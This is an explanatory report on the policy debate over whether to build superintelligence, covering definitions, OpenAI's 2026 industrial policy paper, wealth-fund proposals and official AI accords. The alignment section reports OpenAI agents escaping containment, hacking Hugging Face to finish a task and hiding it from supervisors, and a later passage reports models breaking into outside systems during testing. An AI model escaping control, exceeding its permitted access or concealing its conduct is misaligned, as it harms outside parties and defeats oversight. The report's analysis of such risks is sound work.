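# Whether to Build Superintelligence, and Why Policy Debates Often Take the Decision as Given

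## Superintelligence and three questions about it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, from scientific research and programming to strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built it yet, but several frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, say they intend to. The heads of OpenAI and Meta have predicted success within the coming years, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive work, and many writers treat it as the step before superintelligence.

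People have very large hopes and fears about superintelligence. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* forecasts faster work on new drugs, materials and climate models, and better lives in a world of widely shared abundance. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction.

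### Three definitions

The parties to the debate define superintelligence differently. OpenAI gave its definition in April 2026, in a paper of policy proposals that The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* summarised. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, gave another in the preamble to its Statement of October 2025. The third is in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. This report takes the wording of the bill's definition from Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

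| Who gave the definition | What a system must do to count |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Be "capable of outperforming the smartest humans", even when those humans have help from AI |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | "Significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" |
| Sponsors of the Act, September 2026 | Exceed "human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or be able "to destroy or disempower humanity" |

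Suppose a system writes better software, legal briefs and scientific papers than any person working alone, and is better by a wide margin in nearly every field. A leading biologist with a good AI assistant still gets better results than the system does by itself, because she is better at choosing which experiments to run. The system is superintelligent under the Act and under the Statement, which compares it with humans alone, but not under OpenAI's definition, because some humans with AI help still outperform it. If the Act became law, the system's makers could face prison, though they could truthfully say they had not reached superintelligence as OpenAI defines it.

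OpenAI's comparison also doesn't specify which AI the humans may use. If they may use the system being tested, they can always accept its answer, so they need never do worse than it does. A system would then count as superintelligent only once human involvement made its results worse, which is a much higher bar than beating every expert in the world.

The Act's bar is lower and less clear. "Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of an ordinary person or of the best specialist alive. A weaker version of the example system that beat the typical professional in most fields but lost to the top experts would fail the Statement's test, and whether it fell under the Act would depend on how a court read the phrase. The Act's alternative test, the power to disempower humanity, does not require breadth, so a system good only at breaking into computers and designing pathogens could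 meet it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, uses looser wording, under which a system need only "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill would separately outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, existing models already have them.

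In US federal documents, "superintelligence" can now also refer to an ordinary chatbot. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and promised to encourage it. Common Dreams pointed out that Trump did not seem to know the word already had a specific meaning.

### Alignment, loss of control and self-improvement

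Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims that its makers or users intend. This is difficult because engineers train a model rather than writing its aims into it directly. Training adjusts an enormous number of internal settings until the model's outputs score well, and a system can learn to score well in ways that nobody wanted. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that during a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI firm, to find answers that would complete their assignment. In messages to one another, the agents acknowledged that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, and they tried to hide it.

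Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. If a system is misaligned but people can still switch it off, its makers can repair it. The worst fears concern a system that is both misaligned and beyond correction. People could also lose control gradually, without any AI system escaping or attacking, if governments and firms handed one major decision after another to AI because it decided faster or better. This is usually called handover.

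Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, wrote that early superintelligent systems might quickly build more advanced ones, and that the result could be an "intelligence explosion". Whether this happens depends partly on whether research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose a company needs twelve months to build a successor to its best model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the next. The successors arrive after 12, 18, 21 and 22½ months, and however many there are, all of them arrive within two years. Now suppose that each model doubles the speed of research, but each successor takes twice as much research as the one before. The wait then stays at twelve months. Real research also has to wait for chips, and for experiments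 that no amount of intelligence can speed up. The difference matters for policy because, in the explosive case, a society that planned to decide about superintelligence once it was close might have only months to do so.

By late 2026 AI was already doing part of this research. In April OpenAI reported that frontier systems had moved from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, and called the transition to superintelligence "already underway". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) noted that superintelligence did not yet exist. In early November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason reported that METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and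 development. The same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, among the most famous problems in mathematics, which he had worked on with the company's model Claude. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. METR's outside estimate is more useful evidence on self-improvement than executives' statements, because executives have money to raise and may talk up their own products.

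### Whether, how fast, and on what terms

Public arguments about superintelligence tend to mix three questions: whether anyone should build it at all, how fast to develop it, and how to share the gains and limit the harm. Sanders moved between the first two in one interview, in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). He gave advice about speed, saying "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" and then asked whether people really want a superintelligence that could act independently of human control, which is a question about whether to build it.

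Landes made the same separation in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, which covers the demands that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona posted after the November 2026 elections: a pause in advanced AI development, federal regulation, and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The pause concerns speed, the regulation concerns harm, and only the ban addresses whether to build superintelligence. A person can support any one of the three without the others. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and is clearly not an opponent of advanced AI, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

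Questions about sharing and safety concern what governments should do if superintelligence arrives. Bostrom and colleagues openly treated its arrival as an assumption, declined to argue that it was plausible or probable, and worked out what good policy would look like in that case. Such work can be good without justifying the assumption, just as an engineer can devise a fair scheme for dividing a dam's electricity and rehousing the villagers without showing that flooding the valley is a good idea.

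Some simple algebra shows how much a sharing plan can settle. Let p be the chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe (the quantity that people in the field call p(doom)). Let G be the value of the outcome if all goes well, L its value after a catastrophe, and N the value of a future without superintelligence. Someone who judges by expected value will favour building only if

(1 − p) × G + p × L > N.

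A public wealth fund that pays every citizen, as OpenAI proposes, raises G for people who would otherwise gain little. If N is 1, L is 0 and p is 0.2 (again invented numbers), building is worthwhile for a household only if G is above 1.25, and a generous fund may well raise a poor household's G above that. The fund therefore bears on whether to build, but it doesn't change p, and if p were 0.6 the same household would need G above 2.5. Safety rules do affect p, though somebody still has to judge how much of the remaining risk is acceptable, and on whose behalf. The calculation also leaves out objections unrelated to risk or income. Someone who thinks people should go on running their own societies may refuse any handover, even if p were zero and the monthly payments were large.

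### Who decides now

Company boards and investors decide whether to build superintelligence. A board approves spending on chips, data centres and staff, investors choose whether to supply the money, and engineers train the model. None of these steps requires federal permission in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based. Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets developers share models with the government before release, a process that ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes as voluntary. The Senate and House versions of the Act were still in committee in November. Landes says the administration relies on voluntary commitments instead of binding safety rules.

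Under a default like this, doing nothing lets development go ahead. Developers need no law to proceed, but stopping them takes a majority in both chambers and either a president's signature or the votes to override a veto. The default did not come from a considered decision in favour of superintelligence. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls that before AI's larger effects appeared, it was hard to convince most policymakers and companies that anything but laissez-faire made sense. He adds in their defence that nobody knew what form those effects would take, so even a willing government would have struggled to write good rules.

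Executives give their own answers in public. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", while proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Wang went further that month and urged the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of Wang's essay but noted that it did not say Meta would slow down or stop, or that government should make it do so. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, Fithian proposed an immediate halt to training new frontier models and a deal with China, which he said would take power out of industry leaders' hands. Researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Act by name, but this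 gives them no vote on what their employers train.

### The question before 2025

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, asked whether people should develop genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large installations, but these newer technologies could copy themselves, so the damage from one accident or malicious act might spread without limit. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up developing the technologies that are too dangerous and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. There was a precedent in the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same.

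Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, narrowed the subject to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, so intelligence does not bring good values with it, and that whatever its goal, a machine will usually do better at it by staying switched on and acquiring resources. He concluded that a machine far more capable than people could end up in conflict with them and win, and that its makers may get only one chance to set its goals correctly. Bostrom wanted researchers to solve the problem of control before anyone built such a machine, and to hold back dangerous technologies while protective ones caught up, but he did not conclude that nobody should ever build it. Much of the research that followed took up control and left Joy's question aside.

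The question came back in March 2023, days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a later bill, reproduces the central passage. The signatories asked, "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" and held that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. They requested only a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which governments should impose if companies would not agree to it. More than 1,000 people signed, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No frontier company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within months. The Institute's Statement of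 October 2025 asked instead for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

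## How plans to share the benefits pass over the question

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page policy paper published on 6 April 2026, covers taxes, working hours, the electricity grid and safety rules. It appeared about six months after the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Critics complain that plans like this set out how to share the gains and limit the harm but leave out the question of whether to build superintelligence at all. The paper is a good test of this complaint because it is detailed and OpenAI is also trying to build superintelligence.

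### What OpenAI proposed

The biggest proposal is a public wealth fund, a pool of investments that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, including people who own no shares. The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that OpenAI's plan did not specify where the money would come from and left policymakers and AI companies to work that out together.

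OpenAI also suggested higher taxes on company profits and on the capital gains of the richest, and possibly new taxes on automated labour, because taxes on wages fund much of the American welfare system, which would run short of money if AI replaced many workers. It proposed that employers and unions run trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, keeping output constant, and where a trial worked they could make the shorter week permanent. Extra benefits, such as cash payments and wage insurance, would start automatically when job losses passed a preset threshold and phase out once conditions stabilised.

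OpenAI's proposed safety measures include audits of advanced models and an incident-reporting system modelled partly on aviation, where airlines report even near misses so that others can learn from them. OpenAI also asked for plans to contain dangerous AI systems that "cannot be easily recalled" because they act on their own and can copy themselves. Patheos' *OpenAI’s Proposed “Industrial Policy”* reproduces that passage from a summary by Axios.

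OpenAI writes in the paper's opening paragraph that "we're beginning a transition toward superintelligence". It then proposes to manage the change democratically, so that people have "real power" over the kind of AI future they get. The public would therefore get this power after the transition had started. In the post introducing the paper, OpenAI invites people to refine, challenge or "choose among" its ideas. None of the proposals that Axios and Gardels list would let the public decline superintelligence.

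Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the launch event that superintelligence might not arrive, because the company might be wrong or might "hit some wall" (OpenAI, *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI*, 2026). But that would be a technical failure rather than a public decision to stop. He also said that democratising AI meant giving people a voice in its direction as well as access to it. OpenAI's *Our principles* goes further and commits the company to ensuring that democratic processes, and not just AI labs, make the key decisions about AI. Whether to build superintelligence is surely one of those decisions, so by its own principle OpenAI should want the public to make it.

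### Two earlier plans

Proposals to share the gains from advanced AI are older than OpenAI's paper. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large, such as more than one per cent of the world's economic output. Signing would cost a company little, because the promise would apply only if it became richer than any company in history. Two of O'Keefe's co-authors, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, also worked with Bostrom on the paper that assumed superintelligence would arrive.

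Altman published his own plan in March 2021, in an essay called "Moore's Law for Everything". He proposed an American Equity Fund that would collect yearly taxes on large companies, payable in shares, and on privately held land, payable in cash. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly distribution. The Windfall Clause was conditional, but Altman made a forecast, and he ended by calling the coming changes unstoppable. OpenAI's 2026 paper, which describes a transition that has already begun, is much closer to the essay than to the clause.

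### Lovely's argument

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued against this way of consulting the public in November 2026, while writing about Anthropic in his newsletter Obsolete. Axios had reported that executives at other companies objected to what they saw as a common view inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that he had always wanted legitimate democratic processes to govern AI.

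Lovely answered that a legitimate process for a technology this important would have to start with whether to build it. He thinks Amodei and a few others have already made that choice for everyone, and that the public may eventually get to comment on the details. He cites an exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles that guide Claude. They could suggest how Claude should behave, and Anthropic could use or ignore their suggestions. Lovely calls this little more than "market research" and says the companies ask people how they would "tweak" the machine, "not whether it should exist at all".

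The argument applies to OpenAI's paper too, because OpenAI asked the public for ideas about the terms on which superintelligence should arrive. It depends on the premise that democratic control must begin with the decision whether to build. Amodei could reply that democracies rarely vote on a technology before it exists, and that Congress is free to ban this one at any time. Lovely tries to answer this with a comparison to nuclear weapons. He suggests that nobody would be satisfied if an entrepreneur had built the first atomic bomb and was merely open to letting governments have a say in its use.

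Lovely put five questions to Amodei:

1. Would Americans democratically decide to build a technology designed to replace their labour?
2. Would the public of any other country?
3. Would any public vote to allow recursive self-improvement, in a referendum for instance?
4. Is the AI industry compatible with democracy, given that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has described AI that needs so much capital as anti-democratic?
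5. Does Amodei disavow an old internal slide by another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, that imagined a "utopia ruled by god in a box"?

Amodei had not answered the questions when Lovely published them. The first three are really predictions that the public would refuse, and surveys can provide some evidence of whether Lovely is right. The fourth and fifth concern Anthropic's consistency, and Amodei could answer both without addressing whether to build superintelligence.

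Some of Amodei's statements support Lovely. In the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" he wrote that society must have a say in how people *use* the technology, and on CBS he said joint oversight by elected governments would take years, although he has also written that very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. But the same essay asks for the ability to slow AI progress deliberately, which is more than a tweak but less than a choice about whether the technology should exist.

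### Planning for an event and endorsing it

People can plan for an event without endorsing it, but that is a weaker defence when they are also causing the event. A speaker at OpenAI's launch compared the moment to early 2020, when he walked through San Francisco in a mask while the restaurants were full, knowing that COVID was coming. Nobody in San Francisco could have stopped the pandemic, whereas OpenAI can decide what it trains, although a halt at OpenAI would not stop its competitors.

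One way to separate planning from endorsement is to ask whether each proposal would still make sense if the country decided not to build superintelligence. If it would, it is a precaution and doesn't commit the country to building. A proposal that would lose much of its value gives people a reason to go ahead.

| OpenAI's proposal | What would happen if the country declined |
|---|---|
| Health and pension benefits that workers keep when they change jobs | Still useful |
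| Audits and incident reports | Still useful for existing models |
| Extra benefits that start when job losses pass a threshold | Would pay out only if existing AI cost enough jobs |
| Trials of a 32-hour week | Could go ahead, with smaller gains to share |
| Public wealth fund | Its AI shares would probably lose value |
| Faster expansion of the energy supply for AI | Some of the new capacity might have no buyer |

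Most of the paper passes this test. The clearest exception is energy, where OpenAI asked for subsidies, investment credits and new federal powers to speed up construction, which would help companies build more capable systems. Minutes' *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, by a writer who works in AI and strongly supports it, does not object to companies asking for subsidies, but argues that they should be honest about what they are asking for. A government that agreed to OpenAI's energy requests would be taking a side on whether to build superintelligence, even if it thought it was only preparing for it.

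The public wealth fund is harder to judge because its effect depends on what it owns and who controls it. Even a plan consisting only of precautions could in practice commit a society to superintelligence by determining what people discuss, giving them money instead of a say in the decision, or making them financially dependent on AI companies.

### Setting the agenda

People can debate only so many things at once, and a detailed plan tends to become the thing they debate. OpenAI backed its choice of subject by offering research grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, for work that "builds on these and related policy ideas". By June it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox. Research on how a country might refuse superintelligence was arguably a related idea, but the invitation plainly wasn't written with that work in mind.

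Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at the United Nations technology office, told Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, that OpenAI had the most at stake in the conversation it had started. She thought people should not dismiss the paper for this reason, but should make sure the conversation did not end with OpenAI. She also thought OpenAI was right that governments were behind. Gardels defended the paper on similar grounds. He is wary of big technology companies' proposals, but thought OpenAI was filling a gap because neither American party had offered anything as comprehensive.

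The evidence that OpenAI controlled the agenda is weak. Soribel Feliz, who advised the US Senate on AI in 2023 and 2024, told Goldman that nine Senate forums had already covered most of these ideas, so OpenAI was mostly repeating an existing agenda. The paper also did not keep the question of whether to build superintelligence out of politics for long, since Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban it less than six months later. A luckier or more skillful attempt might have done better, but the worry about this particular paper looks exaggerated.

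### Payment in place of consent

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, acknowledged at the launch that many workers were worried that AI would replace them. He suggested that the companies begin by advocating policies that would support people no matter what happened. Workers could then trust the companies and talk with them about how to use AI at work. Achiam clearly meant this kindly, and frightened people probably do find it easier to discuss new tools when they know they can pay the rent. But in his plan the support comes first, and the conversation that follows is about how to use AI.

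People can be compensated for something they never agreed to. When a government takes a house to build a road, it pays the owner a fair price, but she may accept the money and still believe that the road is a mistake. Accepting it would show that she agreed only if she could have kept the house by refusing. Likewise, accepting a dividend from a wealth fund would not show that a citizen agreed to superintelligence, because refusing the dividend would not stop it from being built.

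The payments would also reach fewer people than the risk would. The wealth fund would pay only US citizens, but a system that escaped human control would also endanger people in Kenya and Peru. Achiam did include people in poor countries among those who ought to benefit, but a fund that pays only Americans can't resolve their objections.

Patheos, a website about religion, proposes a different way to refuse. In a free market, consumers who dislike a product don't buy it and investors who expect no profit don't fund it, so together they could reject AI or settle for a more modest kind. This works for many products but badly for superintelligence, because people who refuse withhold only their own money. If half the population never bought an AI product, the other half and a few rich investors could still pay for superintelligence, and if it got out of control, it would harm buyers and non-buyers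 alike.

Minutes doubts that there would be any payment. OpenAI's paper commits the company to no new tax, no shares and no part of its profits, and its largest offer is credit for OpenAI's own products. Norway's wealth fund works because Norway taxes oil at about 78 per cent, and Alaska's because the state's constitution sets aside a quarter of its mineral royalties. Minutes also objects to OpenAI's comparison with the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s. Workers won those reforms through decades of strikes, in which company guards and soldiers killed many of them, rather than receiving them from industry after a consultation. Since April the companies have become a little more specific. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported in October that Anthropic had promised 5 per cent of its shares to a fund for public benefit, subject to shareholder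 approval, but had not settled who would benefit.

### A financial stake in continuing

If every citizen held shares in AI companies, a halt would cost them money, so they would all have some reason to vote against it. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares OpenAI's wealth fund to enrolling the whole population in a generative AI mutual fund, which would link social programmes to the industry's success.

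The size of this effect depends on how much the public owns. Gardels quotes Altman's earlier plan, which would tax companies above a certain valuation at 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares. Suppose that a company pays by issuing new shares, so that each year the fund receives 2.5 per cent of the enlarged company and every existing holding shrinks to 97.5 per cent of its former share. The fund's earlier holdings shrink along with everyone else's. If the fund never sells, then after n years the other shareholders own 0.975ⁿ of the company and the fund owns

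1 − 0.975ⁿ.

The fund would own 2.5 per cent of the company after one year, about 12 per cent after five, about 22 per cent after ten, and more than half after 28.

Altman has since suggested a smaller, one-off transfer in which leading AI companies would give the government 5 per cent of their equity, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value such a stake in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI at about $800 billion, implying a combined value of about $16 trillion for the six companies. The table below uses that valuation and a population of 340 million. It assumes that the companies' value would halve under a ban on superintelligence (an invented figure) and otherwise stay the same.

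| Public stake in the six companies | Value of the stake | Loss per resident if a ban halved it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent, transferred once | $0.8 trillion | about $1,200 |
| 22 per cent, after ten years of Altman's levy | $3.6 trillion | about $5,300 |
| 50 per cent | $8 trillion | about $11,800 |

Households would notice a cut in their yearly payments more than these losses of capital. If the 22 per cent fund paid out 4 per cent of its value each year, each resident would get about $420, and the ban would reduce that to $210. Few people who feared for their jobs or their children's lives would change their vote over $210 a year. The government would be under more pressure, because it would be giving up about $70 billion a year. If it had already promised that money to pensioners, ministers would have a strong incentive to doubt the dangers of superintelligence.

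Share prices would also give citizens poor information about those dangers. An investor who thinks a company may go bankrupt will pay less for its shares. But if superintelligence killed everyone, she would be no worse off for having owned shares than for having kept her money in a bank, so the risk of extinction gives her no reason to pay less. The balance of a citizen's public account could therefore rise every year while the chance of extinction rose too.

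Some funds would create a much stronger incentive than others. Anthropic's would receive, at the board's discretion, another 2 per cent of the company's shares for every 50 per cent rise in its value above a baseline, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would start with a 5 per cent stake worth $50 billion. If the company's value then rose to $1.5 trillion, the fund would hold 7 per cent, worth $105 billion, more than double the original amount. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, and it is one for the fund's beneficiaries, but they would also lose more than ordinary shareholders if governments held the company back.

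Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, describes how Norway invests its oil money in thousands of companies around the world. Norway could close its oil fields tomorrow and keep most of the income from its fund. An American fund that sold its AI shares and bought a broad mix of other companies would likewise give the public less reason to oppose a halt. OpenAI's proposed fund would partly do this, since it would invest in both AI companies and the wider set of firms that adopt AI. Zuckerman suspects that a fund might protect AI companies from regulation and competition, and that they may want one for that reason.

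Sanders would handle the incentive by giving the public votes in the companies. The bill he introduced in June 2026 would take half of the stock of the largest AI companies in a one-time tax. The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026) puts the fund at $7 trillion and reports that an independent seven-member commission would hold the voting shares. In his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders argues that Americans must be able to slow AI down and that the bill would let them. Every citizen would then have a larger financial reason to want development to continue than under any of Altman's plans, but the commission, unlike passive shareholders, would have the power to stop it. It is hard to predict whether the commission would use that power against the interests of its own fund.

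### Criticism of the plan itself

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's paper is about its terms or its sincerity, and even if all of it is correct, it would not settle whether to build superintelligence. Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, a free-market review for Reason, praises the portable benefits and the support for new businesses. He objects to the taxes because they would discourage investment and research, and to the wealth fund because governments already manage public money badly, with state and local pension plans underfunded by about $1.48 trillion. He wants superintelligence to arrive in a freer economy.

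Salvaggio thinks OpenAI's paper mainly serves as marketing, and that talk of a superintelligent future draws attention away from the systems the company sells now. He points out that the paper recommends audits, incident reports and wider public access to AI, much as the Californian bill SB 1047 had done, and that OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto that bill. He allows that the company may have objected to the details, or to a single state making the rules. Lovely takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously and wants the public to decide on it, whereas in April Salvaggio thought only the technology's most enthusiastic boosters could see a superintelligent future in existing products.

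Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, described the paper as cover for "regulatory nihilism". He argued that changes this large need years of political work, and that OpenAI could show it was serious by redirecting its lobbying money towards them. If he is right, development of superintelligence would continue without the public having chosen it, and most of the promised sharing would never happen.

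### Loss of control in OpenAI's plan

OpenAI can fairly reply that it was open about the dangers. The paper lists "the loss of alignment or control over increasingly powerful systems" among the serious risks, and calls for safeguards to keep advanced systems safe and controllable as they become more capable. It also includes a plan for responding to AI systems that escape and copy themselves, and few companies publish such plans for their own products. Altman also had a good reason for publishing early. He argued at the launch that the public and its leaders are likely to make better decisions if they have more time to debate ideas first.

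But the paper treats these dangers as problems to reduce on the way to superintelligence, and its list of risks sets no level of danger at which the company or the country should give up. OpenAI has come nearest to the question of whether to build superintelligence at all in *Built for broad benefit*, which supports an organisation that could help the world coordinate, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Slowing down would give safety work and society time to catch up. The same document describes OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher and the possibility that AI will do a significant share of the company's research by March 2028.

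## Why policy debates take the decision as given

Critics say that OpenAI's paper takes the decision to build superintelligence as given, and they say the same of governments. Readers can check the claim about governments by looking in official texts on AI for a clause that would let somebody conclude that a system should not be built. Rules for making a system safer before its release do not count, because they assume that it will be built.

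### Four official texts

Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after technology executives had suggested slowing frontier development. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its own models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems.

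Eighty-seven countries, including the United States, China and Russia, have endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February. EU leaders produced no comparable document in Dublin on 13 November. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Nicușor Dan, după primul summit în care liderii UE au discutat*, Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said afterwards that the meeting was not meant to take decisions. The best evidence is therefore the agenda that António Costa, the president of the European Council, announced beforehand (quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week*) and what the leaders told the press. The last text is the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), the US government's AI strategy of July 2025, which opens with a statement by Trump.

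| Text | Wording | Nearest it comes to "do not build" |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | "Every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" | Companies must fix the problems that their audits find |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Today's choices "will shape the AI-enabled world that future generations will inherit" | Nothing |
| Dublin meeting, November 2026 | "How the EU can strengthen its competitiveness and AI sovereignty" | A comparison with testing medicines before release |
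| US strategy, July 2025 | "Achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" | Tests of frontier models for national security risks |

None of this wording passes, though the Dublin comparison comes closest. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the leaders had discussed how to control new frontier AI and had considered the example of medicines, which companies must test thoroughly before anyone can use them, according to LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. Drug regulators do reject medicines, so a European AI regulator with similar powers could refuse a model, but only after it had been built. An untested drug is harmless in a locked cupboard, but OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during testing in the summer of 2026, and some of the targeted organisations never noticed,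 according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

The test is a little unfair to some of these texts, because they concern AI in general rather than superintelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that even the Accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI broadly. But the Accord deals specifically with the companies that train frontier models, and an earlier official text for such companies contains a clause that passes the test. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to "not develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. However, each company chose its own thresholds and faced no penalty for ignoring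 them. Two years later five of the same companies signed the Accord, and none of the commitments that webindia123 reports includes such a threshold.

The international summits changed in the same direction. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, contrasts the Delhi declaration with the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 signatories issued at the first summit in 2023 with a heavy focus on safety. The Delhi text uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". So the complaint is largely correct about recent official texts, but governments and companies have included the possibility of refusal in an agreement before.

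### The belief that superintelligence is inevitable

People who assume superintelligence is coming anyway have no reason to discuss whether to build it. After the Dublin meeting, the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, called AI "a reality in the modern technological era" and said it would continue to be one. That is true of the AI people use now, but it is easy to extend the claim to systems that nobody has built and that might never exist.

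Remarks that treat superintelligence as inevitable reflect technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a path of its own and that societies adapt to it. Most historians and sociologists use the term as a criticism. When they study how a particular machine was designed, they usually find people with competing interests who could have chosen differently. In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a limited form of determinism. He argued that both sides can be right at different scales. Choices are easy to see over a few years in one country, but over centuries and across many countries, societies that started far apart have ended up with similar weapons and factories.

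Dafoe's explanation is competition. Societies adopt different technologies for many reasons. Those whose technologies bring wealth or military strength grow or conquer their neighbours, and the rest copy them or decline. Eventually most societies use the stronger technology, even if many people disliked it. This explanation depends on competition being strong, because where it is weak, a society can refuse a useful technology and survive. Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how Japan, unified and closed to most foreigners, largely turned away from firearms in the seventeenth century. Historians dispute how complete the change was, but it lasted only while Japan had no serious rivals. American warships arrived in 1853, and within decades Japan had a modern army.

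Competition to build superintelligence is strong now, so Dafoe's account gives determinists some support. But the strength of that competition is partly a matter of policy, because an agreement among the competitors would weaken it. The account also requires that the technology benefit whoever adopts it, as a gun does by making its owner stronger. A superintelligent system might not benefit an owner who can't control it, and a country that understood this would have no competitive reason to build one.

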